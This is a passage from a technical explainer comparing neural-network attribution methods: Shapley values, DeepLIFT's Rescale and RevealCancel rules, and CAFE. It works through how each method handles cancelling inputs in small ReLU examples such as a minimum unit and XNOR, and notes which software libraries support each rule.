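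Single ablation therefore detects only the input that lowers the output. A doctor would learn that the worsening pain lowered the estimate by 0.9, but not what had raised it. The opposite test starts from the reference and adds one input at a time. It detects only the input that raises the output, and gives (0.9, 0). Neither pair satisfies completeness. With two inputs, the Shapley values are the averages of the two tests' results.

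With more inputs, single ablation can miss a conflict completely. Take y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) at (1, 1, 1), where the pre-activation is −1. Removing x₂ or x₃ alone raises it only to 0, so the output stays at 0. Removing x₁ lowers it further. All three ablation scores are zero, although x₁ alone would have produced an output of 1 (our calculation). Detecting the conflict requires removing x₂ and x₃ together.

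### A definition of conflict

Dejl and colleagues turn these comparisons into definitions, which apply to sets of inputs and not only to single ones. Write f(x∖C) for the output after every input in the set C has returned to its reference value, with the other inputs unchanged. A set C counteracts another set C′ if

[f(x) − f(x∖C)] / [f(x∖C) − f(x∖(C ∪ C′))] < 0

The numerator is the effect of C on the actual output, and the denominator is the effect of C′ once C is removed. A negative ratio means the two effects have opposite signs.

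In the chest-pain unit, let C contain x₂ and C′ contain x₁. The ratio is (0 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0) = −1, so x₂ counteracts x₁. If the roles are swapped, the numerator and denominator are both 0, so the ratio is undefined and x₁ does not count as counteracting x₂. Two sets are in conflict if at least one counteracts the other, so conflict is mutual even when only one set counteracts the other.

The size of a counteraction is the smaller of the two effects in the ratio:

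min( |f(x) − f(x∖C)| , |f(x∖C) − f(x∖(C ∪ C′))| )

If C does not counteract C′, the size is 0. The conflict magnitude is the larger of the sizes in the two directions. For the chest-pain unit, one direction gives min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9 and the other gives 0, so the magnitude is 0.9. Taking the smaller effect keeps a weak opposing effect from being counted as a strong one. For example, in the linear difference x₁ − x₂ at (1, 0.3), x₂ cancels only 0.3 of what x₁ added, so the magnitude is 0.3 (our calculation).

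Adding an idle input to C would not change the ratio, so Dejl and colleagues focus on minimal conflicts, where no smaller sets would suffice. They prove that an input equal to its reference value never belongs to a minimal conflict. In a linear model, minimal conflicts are exactly the pairs of inputs whose contributions have opposite signs, which matches the intuition that x₁ and x₂ conflict in x₁ − x₂.

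They also derive the form of a minimal conflict in a ReLU unit that is off. C′ is a single input that pushes the pre-activation up, and C is a smallest group of inputs that push it down and whose removal would switch the unit on. In the chest-pain unit, C is x₂ alone. In ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), C is x₂ and x₃ together, and its conflict with x₁ has magnitude 1 (our calculation). They leave biases out of these results because they assume biases can be treated as extra inputs to each layer.

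### Hidden and underreported conflicts

The next definitions compare a method's scores with these magnitudes. When one or more sets C counteract C′ in minimal conflicts, the definitions use the total score of the inputs in C′ and the total for each C.

- The conflicts are **hidden** if the total for C′ is zero, or if the total for some C does not have the opposite sign.
- They are **underreported** if the total for C′ is smaller in size than the largest conflict magnitude, or if the signs are wrong in the same way.

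Every hidden conflict is therefore underreported, but an underreported conflict may be visible. The table applies the definitions to the chest-pain unit, where x₁ must have a score of at least 0.9 and x₂ must have a negative score (our calculation).

| Method | Scores of x₁, x₂ | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP-0, Rescale, Integrated Gradients | 0, 0 | hidden |
| Removing one input from (1, 1) | 0, −0.9 | hidden |
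| Adding one input to (0, 0) | 0.9, 0 | hidden |
| Shapley value | 0.45, −0.45 | underreported |
| Switching x₁ first, then x₂ | 0.9, −0.9 | fully reported |

Dejl and colleagues concede that no method that gives each input a single score can be expected to capture every conflict between a network's inputs and its output. They set a more modest requirement, local conflict awareness. A method meets it on a class of models if it never hides or underreports a minimal conflict at a single neuron in any of those models.

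A single counterexample is enough for a method to fail this test, and the chest-pain unit is one for gradient × input, LRP-0, Rescale and Integrated Gradients. Dejl and colleagues state that gradient-based methods also fail it on networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They expect methods that try many altered inputs to do better but to need much more computation. Shapley values do better on the chest-pain unit because they give both inputs the right signs, but they still fail because 0.45 is less than 0.9. CAFE at its highest conflict setting passes the test on ReLU networks with a reference of zero.

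### Should the standard be 0.9 or 0.45?

The judgment of the Shapley value depends entirely on the choice to measure a conflict by its full size. Dejl and colleagues want x₁'s score to reflect how far x₁ could move the output if nothing counteracted it. That is a reasonable aim, and a score of 0.9 has the advantage that anyone can check it by removing x₂ and reading the output.

The chest-pain example gives another reason to prefer 0.9. The Shapley value is only 0.45 because half of its weight goes to the order in which x₂ comes first. This order passes through (0, 1), a patient who has no chest pain but whose chest pain gets worse with breathing. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the Shapley value uses mixtures of the reference and the input that may be very unlike the training data, and speculate that this could distort the scores. Here the mixture (0, 1) is impossible, and calculating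 the 0.9 doesn't require it.

This argument does not apply to every conflict. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which would usually lower a patient's predicted risk of death but may mean little if the patient has just had a fever-reducing drug. Patients can have either feature without the other, so both orders pass through realistic cases.

A more general objection to the order average is that the credit it gives a suppressed input shrinks as more inputs suppress it, which makes suppressed evidence harder to find. In ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) at (1, 1, 1), either opposing input alone keeps the unit off, so x₁ has an effect only if it switches before both of them. That happens in a third of the orders, and the Shapley values are ⅓, −⅙ and −⅙. With nine opposing inputs, x₁ would get 1/10 (our calculation). Without opposing inputs, its effect is 1 in every case.

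The argument for 0.45 is that the model receives both inputs at once, so chest pain does not come first and the worsening second. x₁ adds nothing to the output when x₂ is present, and would add 0.9 if x₂ were absent. The Shapley value averages these two effects, which gives 0.45. A score of 0.9 is based only on the second, so it counts a potential effect as a share of the actual output.

The definition also sets a minimum for the score of x₁ but no maximum. The pair (100, −100) satisfies completeness, has the right signs and gives x₁ a score above 0.9, so it neither hides nor underreports the conflict (our calculation). A method that exaggerated every conflict could therefore count as locally conflict-aware. Among the paths that never move backwards, only those that give x₁ the largest possible score, 0.9, would pass. An average over these paths fails if it gives any weight to a lower score,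 however sensible the weights.

A reader cannot tell from either pair of scores that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. At (1, 1), the linear unit 0.45x₁ − 0.45x₂ has scores of (0.45, −0.45) and 0.9x₁ − 0.9x₂ has scores of (0.9, −0.9), but in both units each input's effect is independent of the other input (our calculation).

Which of the two sizes is better depends on the purpose of the score. A doctor who wants to know how high the estimate would go if the second symptom turned out to be a mistake needs 0.9. A score of 0.45 is better for dividing the actual change in the output without favouring either order of adding the symptoms. A score of zero for both symptoms serves neither purpose, so the gradient-based methods fail by either standard. The ranking of the other methods depends on the standard chosen. In Dejl and colleagues' synthetic tests, the correct score is the full size of a cancelled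 effect, so a Shapley value of 0.45 is only half the correct score.

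## The minimum of two inputs, and DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule

The two inputs of the chest-pain unit pushed the output in opposite directions. Both inputs of a minimum push it up, but a network of ReLU units computes the minimum by subtracting one input from the other, so cancellation still takes place inside. Shrikumar and colleagues use this case to show why DeepLIFT needs a second rule for nonlinear units. Their network computes

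min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

If i₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs i₁ − i₂, and subtracting this from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₁ is smaller, the ReLU outputs 0, so the final output is i₁. The first input reaches the output both directly and through the hidden unit, while the second reaches it only through the hidden unit.

### How DeepLIFT passes differences back

In DeepLIFT's formulas, Δ stands for the change in a unit's activation from its value on the reference input. If several units x₁, x₂, … together determine a unit t, DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(xᵢ → t), and the contributions must sum to Δt. Dividing a contribution by the change that caused it gives the multiplier:

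m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a slope, except that it covers the whole change from the reference instead of a tiny change around the actual input. Multipliers also combine like slopes. If x reaches z through several units yⱼ, then

m(x → z) = Σⱼ m(x → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the chain rule for multipliers. It lets a program compute the scores of all the inputs in one backward pass, by multiplying the multipliers along each path and adding the results over all paths. An input's score is its total multiplier times its change from the reference.

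The multipliers of single steps come from two kinds of rule. For weighted sums, the Linear rule uses the weight as the multiplier. The bias is the same in both runs, so it drops out of every difference and receives no credit. For a function of one variable, such as the ReLU, completeness requires the total contribution to equal Δy, where y is the unit's output. The Rescale rule's multiplier is therefore Δy/Δz, or the slope if Δz is close to zero.

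This ratio solves the problem of functions that level off. In the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 takes the pre-activation from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2 = ½. The multipliers along the path are −1, ½ and −1. Their product is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients (our calculation).

Rescale also removes a jump in gradient × input scores at thresholds. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input gives x a score of 0 when x is just below 10. When x is just above 10, it gives x slightly more than 10 and the bias −10. Under Rescale, the score of x rises continuously from 0, as the output does.

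On a single unit, Rescale gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients. The pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the reference to the input, so the average slope of the unit's function along that line is Δy/Δz (our calculation). In deeper networks, the hidden activations need not change at a constant rate, so the two methods can differ.

### Why the larger input gets nothing

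From the reference (0, 0) to the input (3, 2), the hidden unit's pre-activation and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the Rescale ratio is 1. By the Linear rule, i₁ contributes +3 to the pre-activation and i₂ contributes −2, and both amounts pass through the ReLU unchanged. The hidden unit enters the output with a weight of −1, so the contributions through it become −3 for i₁ and +2 for i₂.

The direct path adds +3 to i₁'s score, so the contributions from its two paths sum to 0 and the scores are (0, 2). Gradient × input gives the same scores, because a small change in i₁ would not change the output. By our calculation, Integrated Gradients does too, because i₁ is larger than i₂ everywhere on the line between the reference and the input except at the reference itself.

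The score of zero for i₁ is correct for small changes, because i₂ limits the output and i₁ could fall from 3 to 2 without affecting it. But the scores are supposed to explain the output's rise from its reference value, and if i₁ returned to its own reference value of 0, the output would fall from 2 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues call the result misleading because it ignores a dependency between the inputs. i₂ gets its credit for cancelling part of i₁ in the hidden unit, and if i₁ were 0, there would be nothing to cancel.

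When the inputs are switched one at a time, the scores depend on the order. If i₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 until i₂ switches, so i₂ gets the whole rise of 2 and the scores are (0, 2). If i₂ switches first, i₁ gets the whole rise and the scores are (2, 0). The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives (1, 1). Rescale and Integrated Gradients return (0, 2), the scores for switching i₁ first (our calculation).

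The order they return depends on which input is larger. Rescale gives (0, 2.99) at (3, 2.99) and (2.99, 0) at (2.99, 3), so a change of 0.01 in each input moves all the credit from one to the other (our calculation). The pre-activation's contribution to the ReLU's output varies smoothly here, as intended. The credit jumps because Rescale applies one ratio to two large, opposing contributions, and that ratio switches between 0 and 1 where they cancel.

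### Treating the two signs as two players

The RevealCancel rule adds up the positive contributions to a unit's pre-activation, adds up the negative ones separately, and gives each total its own share of the change in the unit's output. Let g be the unit's function, z⁰ its pre-activation at the reference, and Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ the two totals. The shares are

Δy⁺ = ½[g(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰)] + ½[g(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − g(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

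Δy⁻ = ½[g(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − g(z⁰)] + ½[g(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − g(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

These are the two-input Shapley formulas, with the positive total and the negative total in place of the two inputs. The rule then divides Δy⁺ among the positive contributions and Δy⁻ among the negative ones, in proportion to their sizes.

At (3, 2) the positive total is 3, the negative total is −2 and z⁰ is 0. The formulas give

Δy⁺ = ½[3 − 0] + ½[1 − 0] = 2

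Δy⁻ = ½[0 − 0] + ½[1 − 3] = −1

The two shares sum to 1, the unit's actual output. After multiplication by the weight of −1, the hidden path contributes −2 to the score of i₁ and +1 to the score of i₂. The direct path adds +3 to the score of i₁, so both scores are 1, the same as the Shapley values.

At (2, 3) the minimum is again 2, but the hidden unit is off. The totals are 2 and −3, and the formulas give Δy⁺ = ½ × 2 + 0 = 1 and Δy⁻ = 0 + ½ × (−2) = −1. The final scores are again (1, 1). The table shows our calculations for both rules at both points.

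| Contribution to the output | (3, 2), Rescale | (3, 2), RevealCancel | (2, 3), Rescale | (2, 3), RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i₁, direct path | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| i₁, through the hidden unit | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| **i₁, total** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **1** |
| **i₂, through the hidden unit** | **2** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Rescale goes wrong for a different reason at each point. At (2, 3) it misses the inputs' opposing contributions to the hidden unit, as it did in the chest-pain unit. At (3, 2) it keeps both contributions to the unit at full size, and the error arises only at the output, where i₁'s two paths meet and cancel. For any positive inputs, Shrikumar and colleagues find that RevealCancel gives each input half of the minimum.

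The calculation at (2, 3) relies on a detail of the Linear rule. The hidden unit's output changed by 1 − 1 = 0, so its net contribution to the next layer is neither positive nor negative. Multipliers of zero would satisfy completeness, but they would discard the +1 and the −1. DeepLIFT therefore tracks the positive and negative parts of each unit's change separately. When they sum to zero, it assigns half the weight to the positive side of the next unit and half to the negative side to keep both parts.

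Otherwise the Linear rule assigns both parts of a unit to one side, according to the sign of the unit's net contribution. At (3, 2) the hidden unit has parts of +2 and −1 and enters the output with a weight of −1. Its net contribution is −1, so the negative side of the output receives both −2 and +1 (our calculation). This causes no problem because the output is linear. If another ReLU followed, RevealCancel would treat the −2 and the +1 as one negative player and could not reveal a conflict between them.

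### Where RevealCancel departs from the Shapley value

RevealCancel gives exact Shapley values for a unit with one positive and one negative contribution. With more inputs, it approximates them using only the four values in its formulas. Computing exact Shapley values for a unit with n inputs can require the unit's output for 2ⁿ combinations.

In this example, a ReLU with no bias receives contributions of +1, +3 and −2, so its output is 2. We calculated all the scores in the table.

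| Method | +1 | +3 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Rescale | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| RevealCancel | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 0.83 | 2.33 | −1.17 |

For RevealCancel, the positive total is 4 and the negative total is −2. The positive share is ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, which the rule splits in the ratio 1 to 3. The negative share is ½ × 0 + ½ × (2 − 4) = −1.

The Shapley value also counts the third of all orders in which the negative input arrives between the two positive ones. The negative input lowers the output from 1 to 0 in one of these orders and from 3 to 1 in the other, an average effect of −1.5. RevealCancel leaves these orders out because it adds the positive contributions together. It averages only the effects of the negative input coming last, which is −2, and coming first, which is 0.

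Grouping explains the whole gap in this example. Averaging over only the four orders in which the positive inputs are adjacent gives 0.75 and 2.25, which happens to match the proportional split. If the negative contribution is −3 instead, the proportional split becomes a second source of error. Those four orders then give the positive inputs 0.75 and 1.75, the proportional split gives 0.625 and 1.875, and the exact Shapley values are 0.83 and 1.83 (our calculation).

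Grouping can help when many inputs suppress a single one. In the earlier ReLU example with nine opposing inputs, the suppressed input's Shapley value was only 1/10. RevealCancel groups the nine together and gives the suppressed input ½, the same as if it had only one opposing input. Each of the nine gets −1/18 (our calculation). A user looking for suppressed evidence would probably prefer this answer, even though it is the worse approximation.

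Differences from the Shapley value can also build up across layers, because RevealCancel solves a small game at each unit rather than one game for the whole network. For the minimum of three inputs, a network can first compute m = i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₃) and then i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − m). At (4, 3, 2) the output is 2. The Shapley value gives each input ⅔, since the output is zero unless all three are present. RevealCancel gives (1, ½, ½) if m is a separate linear unit.

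The network can compute the same function without m by feeding i₁, i₂ and the first ReLU's output directly into the second ReLU, with weights 1, −1 and 1. RevealCancel then gives (1.2, 0.1, 0.7) (our calculation). The scores change because i₂ and the first ReLU's output, which reached the second ReLU as a single negative contribution in the first design, now arrive separately and fall into opposite groups. This illustrates the objection by Sundararajan and colleagues that DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network computes its function. Rescale happens to give the same scores for both designs, (0, 0, 2), but they credit only one input.

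### Which inputs receive a shared effect

Deng and colleagues explain the differences between the methods by expanding the model as a Taylor series around the reference, a sum of terms that are products of powers of the input changes. Terms that contain a single input are its independent effect, and terms that contain several are interaction effects, which vanish when any of those inputs returns to its reference value. Each method can then be described by how it divides the terms among the inputs.

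The total interaction effect of two inputs can be read from the four corners of the rectangle:

J = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, x₂) + f(r₁, r₂)

For the minimum at (3, 2), J = 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The whole output is a shared effect, and neither input has an effect on its own (our calculation). Completeness requires the two scores to sum to 2, but how to split that sum between the inputs is a choice.

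Integrated Gradients, Rescale, RevealCancel and the Shapley value all assign each input all of its independent effect, but they divide the shared terms differently. The table shows the policies that Deng and colleagues derive, along with the shares we calculated for a term proportional to x₁x₂²x₃, where x₁ and x₂ contribute positively to a unit and x₃ contributes negatively.

| Method | How it divides a shared term | Shares of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
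|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Rescale | in proportion to each input's power | ¼, ½, ¼ |
| Shapley value | equally | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| RevealCancel | half to each sign, then in proportion to the powers | ⅙, ⅓, ½ |

This accounts for the score of −1 in the three-input example. The interaction effect is −1 between the inputs contributing +1 and −2, it is −2 between those contributing +3 and −2, and it is +1 among all three. RevealCancel and the Shapley value both assign the negative input half of each pairwise effect, for a total of −1.5. RevealCancel then adds half of the three-way effect, for a score of −1, while the Shapley value adds a third of it, for a score of −1.17 (our calculation).

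If a shared term involves only inputs of the same sign, RevealCancel divides it as Rescale does. The unit ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 3) outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if either input is missing. The Shapley value gives each input ½, but both DeepLIFT rules give ¼ and ¾, in proportion to the weights (our calculation). RevealCancel corrects only for opposing contributions, not for inputs that act in the same direction but have an effect only together.

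Deng and colleagues also propose principles for a faithful method, including that it should divide each shared effect completely and only among the inputs involved. They find that Rescale, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all of them. For the minimum, (0, 2) and (1, 1) both divide the shared effect completely between the two inputs, so these principles give no reason to prefer one over the other.

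For the DeepLIFT rules, the results cover only a single step between layers, and the experiments that check the theory leave those rules out. A ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink, so Deng and colleagues use softplus, a smooth approximation, to gain insight into ReLU networks. By our calculation, the series for standard softplus around zero converges only for pre-activations between −π and π, and this range shrinks as the curve approaches a ReLU. The corner formula for J avoids this problem because it uses only the model's outputs.

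### When Rescale's zeros are preferable

Shrikumar and colleagues do not recommend RevealCancel in every case. A unit may produce output only when its pre-activation passes a threshold. If everything below the threshold is noise, the inputs to a unit that stays off should all score zero, as they do under Rescale. RevealCancel may give them nonzero scores because it considers what the positive contributions would have done without the negative ones.

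Suppose a unit computes ReLU(z − 1) and receives contributions of +1.5 and −1.2. Their sum of 0.3 is below the threshold, so the output is 0 and Rescale gives (0, 0). Without the negative contribution, the output would have been 0.5, and RevealCancel gives (0.25, −0.25) (our calculation).

The problem is worse with many small contributions. Suppose the same unit receives ten contributions of +0.2 and ten of −0.2. No single contribution could reach the threshold, but the positive ones sum to 2. RevealCancel gives each input a score of 0.05 or −0.05, according to its sign. The exact Shapley values are about 0.0008 and −0.0008, because the running sum rarely exceeds the threshold when the inputs are added in random order (our calculation). The grouping helped in the earlier case of one suppressed input against nine opposing ones, but here it makes noise look about 60 times as important as it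 does under the Shapley value.

A user can't tell noise from suppressed evidence by looking at the unit alone. The chest-pain unit and the noisy unit both output zero, although their positive inputs alone would have activated them, and RevealCancel gives both nonzero scores. The user has to judge from knowledge of the model whether noise or suppressed evidence is more likely. Shrikumar and colleagues use RevealCancel throughout their digit classifier. For DNA sequences, they prefer to use it only in the fully connected layer and to use Rescale in the convolutional layers, where a unit may stay off simply because nothing in its input matches its pattern.

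### Which software offers the rule

Only some software offers a choice between the rules. The original code, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, can apply RevealCancel at every layer, Rescale at every layer, or a genomics setting that combines them as described above. It converts models from Keras, and its developers tested it with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, both now old. An index of scientific software, Ecosyste.ms' *DeepLIFT*, dates the code's last update to about four years ago.

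The kundajelab FAQ suggests DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum for models that this code cannot handle, but says that none of them supports RevealCancel. These packages replace the slope that a deep-learning library uses at each operation, and the FAQ says that RevealCancel does not fit easily into that design. This is probably because a slope is one number per unit, while RevealCancel needs separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts.

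The warning holds for Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models. Its *DeepLift* documentation states that the implementation "supports only Rescale rule" and that RevealCancel is planned for later releases. The genomics toolkit tangermeme builds on Captum's implementation, and its *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* presents DeepLIFT as a "rescale" correction to gradients.

The RevealCancel rule is available in R through the package innsight. *Get the Insights of Your Neural Network* (Koenen, 2025) presents innsight as a counterpart to Captum, and version 0.3.2 appeared in March 2025. According to innsight's *Deep learning important features (DeepLift)*, users can set the rule to "reveal_cancel", although the default is "rescale". The package's test file (innsight, 2023) checks on several randomly initialised networks that the RevealCancel scores sum to the change in the output. This helps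 catch programming errors, but on the minimum, (0, 2) and (1, 1) would both pass because they have the same sum.

Scores labelled "DeepLIFT" in a paper or notebook may therefore come from Rescale alone. The kundajelab FAQ notes that a series of language-task benchmarks by Poerner and colleagues considered only that rule. It also says that DeepLIFT treats inputs with scores near zero as unimportant, but under Rescale such an input may be one of the two inputs to a minimum.

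Captum's current code gives different attributions for the minimum depending on how the function is written. For PyTorch's built-in minimum of two tensors, Captum applies a special rule that averages over the two orders of switching the inputs, which gives (1, 1) at (3, 2). For the same function written as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum applies Rescale to the ReLU and gives (0, 2) (our calculation from the code). A trained network whose ReLU units have learned to compute a minimum can only use the second form, so a test with the built-in function would give a false impression of how Captum handles cancellation.

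## One input acting through two opposing paths, and scores split by sign

In the minimum, the larger input acts on the output through two opposing paths, but RevealCancel can still give it a positive score. In the next example, no single score can show what an input did. XNOR is a function of two binary inputs that equals 0 if exactly one of them is 1, and equals 1 otherwise. Two ReLU units and a bias of 1 compute it:

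y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is 1 at both the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), and 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the reference, switching either input to 1 lowers the output by 1, and then switching the other raises it back to 1. In the network, x₁ pushes the output down through the first hidden unit and up through the second, where it cancels x₂. The same holds for x₂ with the units swapped.

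### Why single scores are zero

Dejl and colleagues report that gradient × input, LRP, Rescale, Integrated Gradients and RevealCancel give both inputs a score of zero here. We worked out the derivations below ourselves.

Both pre-activations are exactly 0, where the slope of a ReLU depends on a software convention. The convention makes no difference here because, if the software uses a slope of s, the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is −s through the first unit and +s through the second, which sum to 0. The pre-activations stay at 0 along the whole line from the reference, so Integrated Gradients also gives zeros. Rescale uses the slope instead of its usual ratio because the pre-activations have not changed. LRP assigns all the relevance to the bias because the hidden units output 0.

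RevealCancel finds the opposing contributions. At the first hidden unit, x₁ contributes +1 and x₂ contributes −1, and the rule turns these into shares of +0.5 and −0.5. The unit enters the output with a weight of −1, which reverses the signs.

| Input | Through the first unit | Through the second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The conflict disappears only when the rule adds the contributions from the two paths. The Shapley value instead hides it by averaging over the orders in which the inputs can switch. Switching x₁ changes the output by −1 if it goes first and by +1 if it goes second. These changes average to 0, so x₁ scores 0, and so does x₂ for the same reason.

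A better formula for a single score would not help. Sundararajan and colleagues propose that a method should be symmetry-preserving: if swapping two inputs never changes the function's output, and the inputs have equal values and equal references, they should get equal scores. In XNOR, completeness requires the two scores to sum to 0 and symmetry requires them to be equal, so both must be 0. Switching the inputs in a fixed order would give (−1, +1), which suggests that the inputs play opposite roles even though their roles are identical. A network that always outputs 1 would also get (0, 0), so a reader could not distinguish it from XNOR by these scores.

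### How CAFE computes two scores

CAFE's positive and negative scores are both magnitudes, so neither is below zero. A score of 1⁺/1⁻ means that the input both raised the output by 1 and lowered it by 1. Subtracting the negative score from the positive one gives a net score, which users can compare with the scores of other methods. The biases have their own pair of scores.

The method computes a positive total P and a negative total N for every unit in a forward pass. It then divides the final totals among the inputs in a backward pass.

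If an input is above its reference value, the difference goes into P. If it is below, the size of the difference goes into N.

**Linear rule.** A positive weight keeps the sign of a contribution and a negative weight reverses it. Write W⁺ for the positive weights and W⁻ for the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, and split the bias b in the same way:

P_new = P × W⁺ + N × W⁻ + b⁺

N_new = P × W⁻ + N × W⁺ + b⁻

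The output of a nonlinear function g cannot be divided exactly between the two totals, P and N, so CAFE's activation rule uses approximations that Dejl and colleagues call flows. Let u be the unit's reference pre-activation, computed by running the network on the reference input with all biases set to zero. The actual pre-activation is then z = u + P − N.

Peak flows include effects that cancelled. For a function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, their definition simplifies to the following (our calculation):

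positive peak flow = max(0, g(z) − g(u)) + K

negative peak flow = max(0, g(u) − g(z)) + K

K = max( g(u + P) − g(max(u, z)), g(min(u, z)) − g(u − N) )

The first term in each flow is the change that actually occurred. K is the cancelled change, estimated from the change that the positive total or the negative total would have caused alone. Because K is added to both flows, their difference still equals the unit's actual change.

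Linear flows leave out most cancelled effects. They multiply P and N by the average slope of g between u and z, as Rescale does. Capping them at the size of the peak flows keeps a steep average slope from producing scores too large for the unit's output.

The user chooses a conflict sensitivity constant c between 0 and 1, which mixes the two kinds of flow:

flow = (1 − c) × linear flow + c × peak flow

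In the backward pass, CAFE divides each flow by the total that produced it to get a multiplier. It holds these multipliers fixed and differentiates the final positive and negative totals with respect to each input's change from its reference. Multiplying the two derivatives by that change gives the input's two scores. The biases get their scores the same way, summed over all layers.

Some activation functions need more than two flows. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and rises back towards zero as they become more negative. In an example from Dejl and colleagues, u = 0, P = 0.5 and N = 1.5, and the output falls by 0.16. The positive total alone would have raised the output by 0.35. The negative total alone would have taken the unit past the lowest point of the dip, leaving the output 0.06 above its actual value. CAFE therefore also tracks flows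 from positive inputs to negative outputs and the reverse. With c = 1, the positive total gets 0.35⁺/0.06⁻ and the negative total gets 0.06⁺/0.50⁻, which together give the actual change of −0.16 (our calculation).

This method can still miss effects inside the dip. If two inputs contribute −2 and −5 to a GELU unit, CAFE gives both a score of about zero, because GELU(−7) is almost the same as GELU(0). The first input alone would lower the output by about 0.05. Dejl and colleagues could search for every peak and trough of the function, but they doubt the extra complexity would make the scores much more useful.

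### The simpler form for ReLU units

With a reference of zero and c = 1, the activation rule for a ReLU reduces to two cases, which Dejl and colleagues derive in their proof that CAFE is locally conflict-aware:

- If the unit is on (P > N), both totals pass through unchanged.
- If the unit is off (P ≤ N), the positive total passes through unchanged, and every negative contribution shrinks by the factor P/N, so that the negative total also becomes P.

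In both cases the unit passes on a positive total of P and a negative total of min(P, N). Their difference is max(0, P − N), the ReLU's output. For other values of c, the totals are the same for a unit that is on, while a unit that is off passes on c × P for each sign (our calculation).

With c = 0, a unit that is off therefore passes on nothing, and CAFE misses the same conflicts as gradient × input. Dejl and colleagues note that its net scores then equal those of gradient × input, LRP and DeepLIFT on ReLU networks with no biases and a reference of zero. They recommend c = 0.5 for users with no preference, since at c = 1 the cancelled effects can overshadow the ones that reached the output. Users can also set c separately for each layer, for example to ignore conflicts among the noisy, low-level features of the early layers.

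The XNOR scores follow from these rules. At (1, 1), each hidden unit has P = 1 from one input and N = 1 from the other, and passes both on. The output weights of −1 then swap the signs. The output receives 1⁻ from x₁ and 1⁺ from x₂ through the first hidden unit, and 1⁺ from x₁ and 1⁻ from x₂ through the second. The output bias adds 1⁺.

Each input therefore scores 1⁺/1⁻ and the bias scores 1⁺/0⁻, as Dejl and colleagues report. The positive scores add up to 3 and the negative scores to 2, and the difference is the output, 1. In a network that always outputs 1 because of its bias, the inputs would score 0⁺/0⁻, so the scores now distinguish the two networks.

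The net scores for XNOR are still (0, 0). By our calculation, the two inputs are in a conflict of magnitude 1 under Dejl and colleagues' definitions, and the net scores don't reflect it. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers conflicts at single neurons. The zeros arise when the contributions of two neurons are combined. CAFE also returns an overall conflict score, which is the smaller of the inputs' total positive and total negative scores. For XNOR it is 2.

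### CAFE on the earlier cases

The table shows the results of applying CAFE, with c = 1 and a reference of zero, to the earlier examples and to XNOR. We calculated all the entries except CAFE's separate scores for XNOR.

| Model and input | CAFE, separate scores | CAFE, net | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1) | 1⁺/0⁻, 0⁺/1⁻ | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 0.9⁺/0⁻, 0⁺/0.9⁻ | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.45, −0.45 |
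| ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) at (1, 1, 1) | 1⁺/0⁻, 0⁺/½⁻, 0⁺/½⁻ | 1, −½, −½ | ⅓, −⅙, −⅙ |
| XNOR at (1, 1) | 1⁺/1⁻, 1⁺/1⁻ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) at (3, 2) | 3⁺/3⁻, 2⁺/0⁻ | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) at (3, 2) | 2⁺/0⁻, 2⁺/2⁻ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the chest-pain unit, P is 0.9 and N is 1. The unit is off, so x₁'s contribution stays at 0.9 and the size of x₂'s shrinks from 1 to 0.9. With c = 0.5, the scores would be (0.45, −0.45), the same as the Shapley values. In the third row, x₁'s score stays at 1 no matter how many inputs suppress it, whereas its Shapley value depends on how many there are.

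CAFE does much worse on the minimum. In the first version of the network, the hidden unit is on, with P = 3 from i₁ and N = 2 from i₂. After the weight of −1 is applied, i₁ has 3⁻ through the hidden unit and 3⁺ through its direct path, so its net score is 0.

The second version computes the same function with i₁ and i₂ swapped. Now i₂ has the direct path, and the hidden unit is off, with P = 2 from i₂ and N = 3 from i₁. CAFE reduces the negative contribution to 2, and the weight of −1 makes it a positive score for i₁, which gets credit for keeping the hidden unit off. The direct path of i₂ adds 2⁺ and its path through the hidden unit adds 2⁻, so its net score is 0.

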